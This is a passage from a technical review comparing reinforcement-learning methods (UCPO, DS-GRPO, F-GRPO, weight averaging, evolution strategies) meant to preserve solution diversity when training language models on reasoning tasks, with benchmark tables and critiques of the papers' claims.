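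A second difficulty is how UCPO measures rarity. Its theory treats each answer as a cluster of solutions that share a strategy, but its formula uses the probability of each complete text. Rad and colleagues show why these probabilities differ by sampling sequences of 80 symbols from a five-letter alphabet with fixed probabilities. In a batch of ten, the most likely sequence was typically more than a trillion times as probable as the least likely, although no strategy was involved. Applied literally to texts whose probabilities differ this much, UCPO's weights would give nearly all of the extra advantage to the least likely one. With four correct rollouts, that text would receive 1.6 times the usual advantage and the other three 0.8 times.

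UCPO nevertheless raised average pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO in three models. More than half of each gain came from the two small AIME tests. Lochab and colleagues also measured the fraction of mathematical expressions in a correct answer that were absent from the other correct answers. It averaged 0.215 with UCPO and 0.182 with GRPO. The increase suggests more varied working, but a model can write different expressions while following the same method.

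### Different treatment for right and wrong answers

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) blame two biases for the collapse. One, which they call "reinforcement bias", is that each correct answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. But proportional gains leave the ratios between correct answers unchanged, so this bias doesn't reduce variety among them, even by the paper's own measure.

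"Selection bias" can reduce variation. In one model of this bias, the trainer samples a single batch of answers and gives zero reward to any correct answer missing from it. Rare answers are more likely to be missed. With β = 0.2, a correct answer in the batch ends up 148 times as likely as a missed one that started with the same probability. Real training draws new samples at every step, so missing an answer once has a much smaller effect.

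Differential smoothing gives correct answers a bonus of −γ log π_ref(y), which is larger for unlikely answers. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal share of each correct answer is proportional to its reference probability raised to the power 1 − γ/β. If γ is half of β, a 50/30/20 split among three correct answers becomes 42/32/26, and if γ equals β, the shares become equal.

Gai and colleagues prove that, at the same distance from the reference model, this method can achieve at least as much accuracy as an ordinary entropy bonus. Their theorem also states that it gives more diversity, but the inequality is printed the wrong way round for their diversity measure. Their proof matches the ratio γ/β, which gives the two methods the same split among correct answers, so the advantage it demonstrates is in accuracy at equal diversity.

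An ordinary entropy bonus encourages variety among wrong answers as well as correct ones, much as mutation produces both harmful and useful variants. It should therefore help most on tasks with many correct solutions. Gai and colleagues found this pattern across four tasks. The bonus lowered pass@8 by 9 percent on logic puzzles, which had an average of 1.5 solutions, and by 6 percent on mathematics problems, which averaged 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 1.0 and 3.4 percent on two versions of Countdown, which averaged 6.5 and 15.7 solutions. The tasks also differ in other ways, but a toy simulation by Lochab and colleagues supports the explanation: stronger entropy bonuses moved more probability to wrong outputs.

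The practical version, DS-GRPO, also adds a penalty for unlikely wrong answers. It improved pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points on mathematics benchmarks. It also removed the usual deficit at large k in a comparison with the base model:

| Difference from the base model, in points | k = 1 | k = 1,024 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.5 | +5.1 | −3.8 |
| DS-GRPO | +12.7 | +6.8 | +1.6 |

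On Countdown, DS-GRPO outperformed GRPO by about 3 percent across different KL penalty strengths, so adjusting that penalty did not achieve the same result.

It is harder to say which part of DS-GRPO helped. As written, its bonus depends on the probability of the whole text, so longer correct answers tend to get a larger bonus. The bonus also applies when all the answers in a group are correct, so groups that would produce no update under GRPO now change the model.

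### Smaller updates from easy problems

F-GRPO, Plyusov and colleagues' method, reduces the weight of groups in which most answers are right by multiplying every advantage by a power of the group's failure rate. With an exponent of one, a group with seven of eight answers right gets an eighth of its usual weight, and an evenly split group gets half.

In the one-problem model, F-GRPO should not preserve any additional methods at a given accuracy. It multiplies the advantage of every rollout in a group by the same number, so all the expected score changes shrink by the same factor and training follows the same path more slowly. F-GRPO can help only by changing the balance between problems, by reducing noise, or through the optimiser and clipping.

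With groups of eight, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 percent. The gain is consistent with a reduction in harmful interference from easy problems. But F-GRPO also makes the average update smaller, and a lower learning rate alone raised GRPO to 69.2 percent. Most of the improvement may therefore come from smaller updates in general.

### Averaged weights and perturbed weights

Another remedy is to average the weights of a trained model with those of an earlier version. In Countdown, this kind of interpolation increased the coverage of known solutions by 37 percent.

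If each variant had its own score, interpolation would recover variety but have no advantage over stopping early at the same accuracy. In the worked example, averaging the starting and final scores gives 83 percent accuracy and a split of 80/13/7, while ordinary training passes through 83 percent with a slightly more varied split of about 76/16/8. Any advantage over stopping early must therefore come from shared parameters, for example if averaging keeps improvements in arithmetic while undoing changes in how the model begins a solution. The gain in coverage alone does not show that advantage, because showing it requires a comparison with a checkpoint of equal accuracy.

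Evolution strategies apply selection to models instead of answers. The trainer makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies and moves the original weights towards those of the copies that scored best. The noise is a true counterpart of mutation, and GRPO has no such counterpart.

Evolution strategies need not preserve variety. When the noise is small, their average update is the plain gradient of the success rate, which raises the score of each correct method in proportion to its share. In the independent-score model, they would then follow the same path as Dr. GRPO. If they kept more methods at equal accuracy, the cause would have to be larger noise, shared parameters or less random movement. A comparison with GRPO that reports only accuracy would not show whether they keep more methods.

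### What the remedies cost

Lochab and colleagues trained three models with several remedies, so the remedies can be compared under similar conditions. The table shows the change from GRPO in average pass@1 and pass@64, in percentage points. The pass@k reward gives credit for getting at least one correct answer among several.

| Method | 1.5B DeepSeek distillation | 7B DeepSeek distillation | Qwen2.5-7B |
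|---|---|---|---|
| UCPO | −2.0 / +3.5 | +0.2 / +3.6 | −0.1 / +4.8 |
| F-GRPO | −2.7 / +2.6 | −0.7 / +1.5 | −2.3 / +3.2 |
| KL-Cov | −0.6 / −0.8 | +1.4 / +2.0 | −2.4 / +1.9 |
| Entropy bonus | −0.1 / +0.2 | +0.6 / +2.1 | −2.7 / +0.6 |
| Pass@k reward | −6.7 / +3.1 | −4.7 / +0.2 | −5.3 / +2.8 |

UCPO has the best balance here, but its developers ran the comparison and may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. The pass@k reward lowers single-attempt accuracy the most. The two distilled models were also limited to 3,072 tokens per answer. They normally reason at much greater length, so part of what they learned may have been to finish within the limit.

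### Which successes separate the explanations

Extra reward for rare answers should increase variety whether selection, chance or a narrow objective reduced it. The successes of G2RPO, UCPO and DS-GRPO are therefore useful but weak evidence about the cause of the lost variety. Remedies that should fail under one of these explanations provide stronger evidence.

The lower learning rate raised pass@256 without lowering pass@1. Under selection alone, the learning rate should not change the mix of methods at a given accuracy. Random movement of the shared parameters would explain this result better than selection within single problems. However, this is only one comparison between training runs, and clipping or Adam could also make the result depend on the step size.

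UCPO's results also point to a gap in the selection model, which predicts that UCPO should barely change the split among correct methods at τ = 0.2. Yet pass@64 rose in all three language models. Either the extra weight UCPO gives to unlikely texts helps across problems, or independent scores poorly describe how methods compete in a transformer.

Researchers could check these explanations on Countdown without embeddings or text probabilities, because a solver can list every solution. Gai and colleagues have already trained DS-GRPO on Countdown. Measuring coverage of those solutions separately on the problems that both GRPO and DS-GRPO solve would show whether DS-GRPO preserved more methods or only solved more problems.
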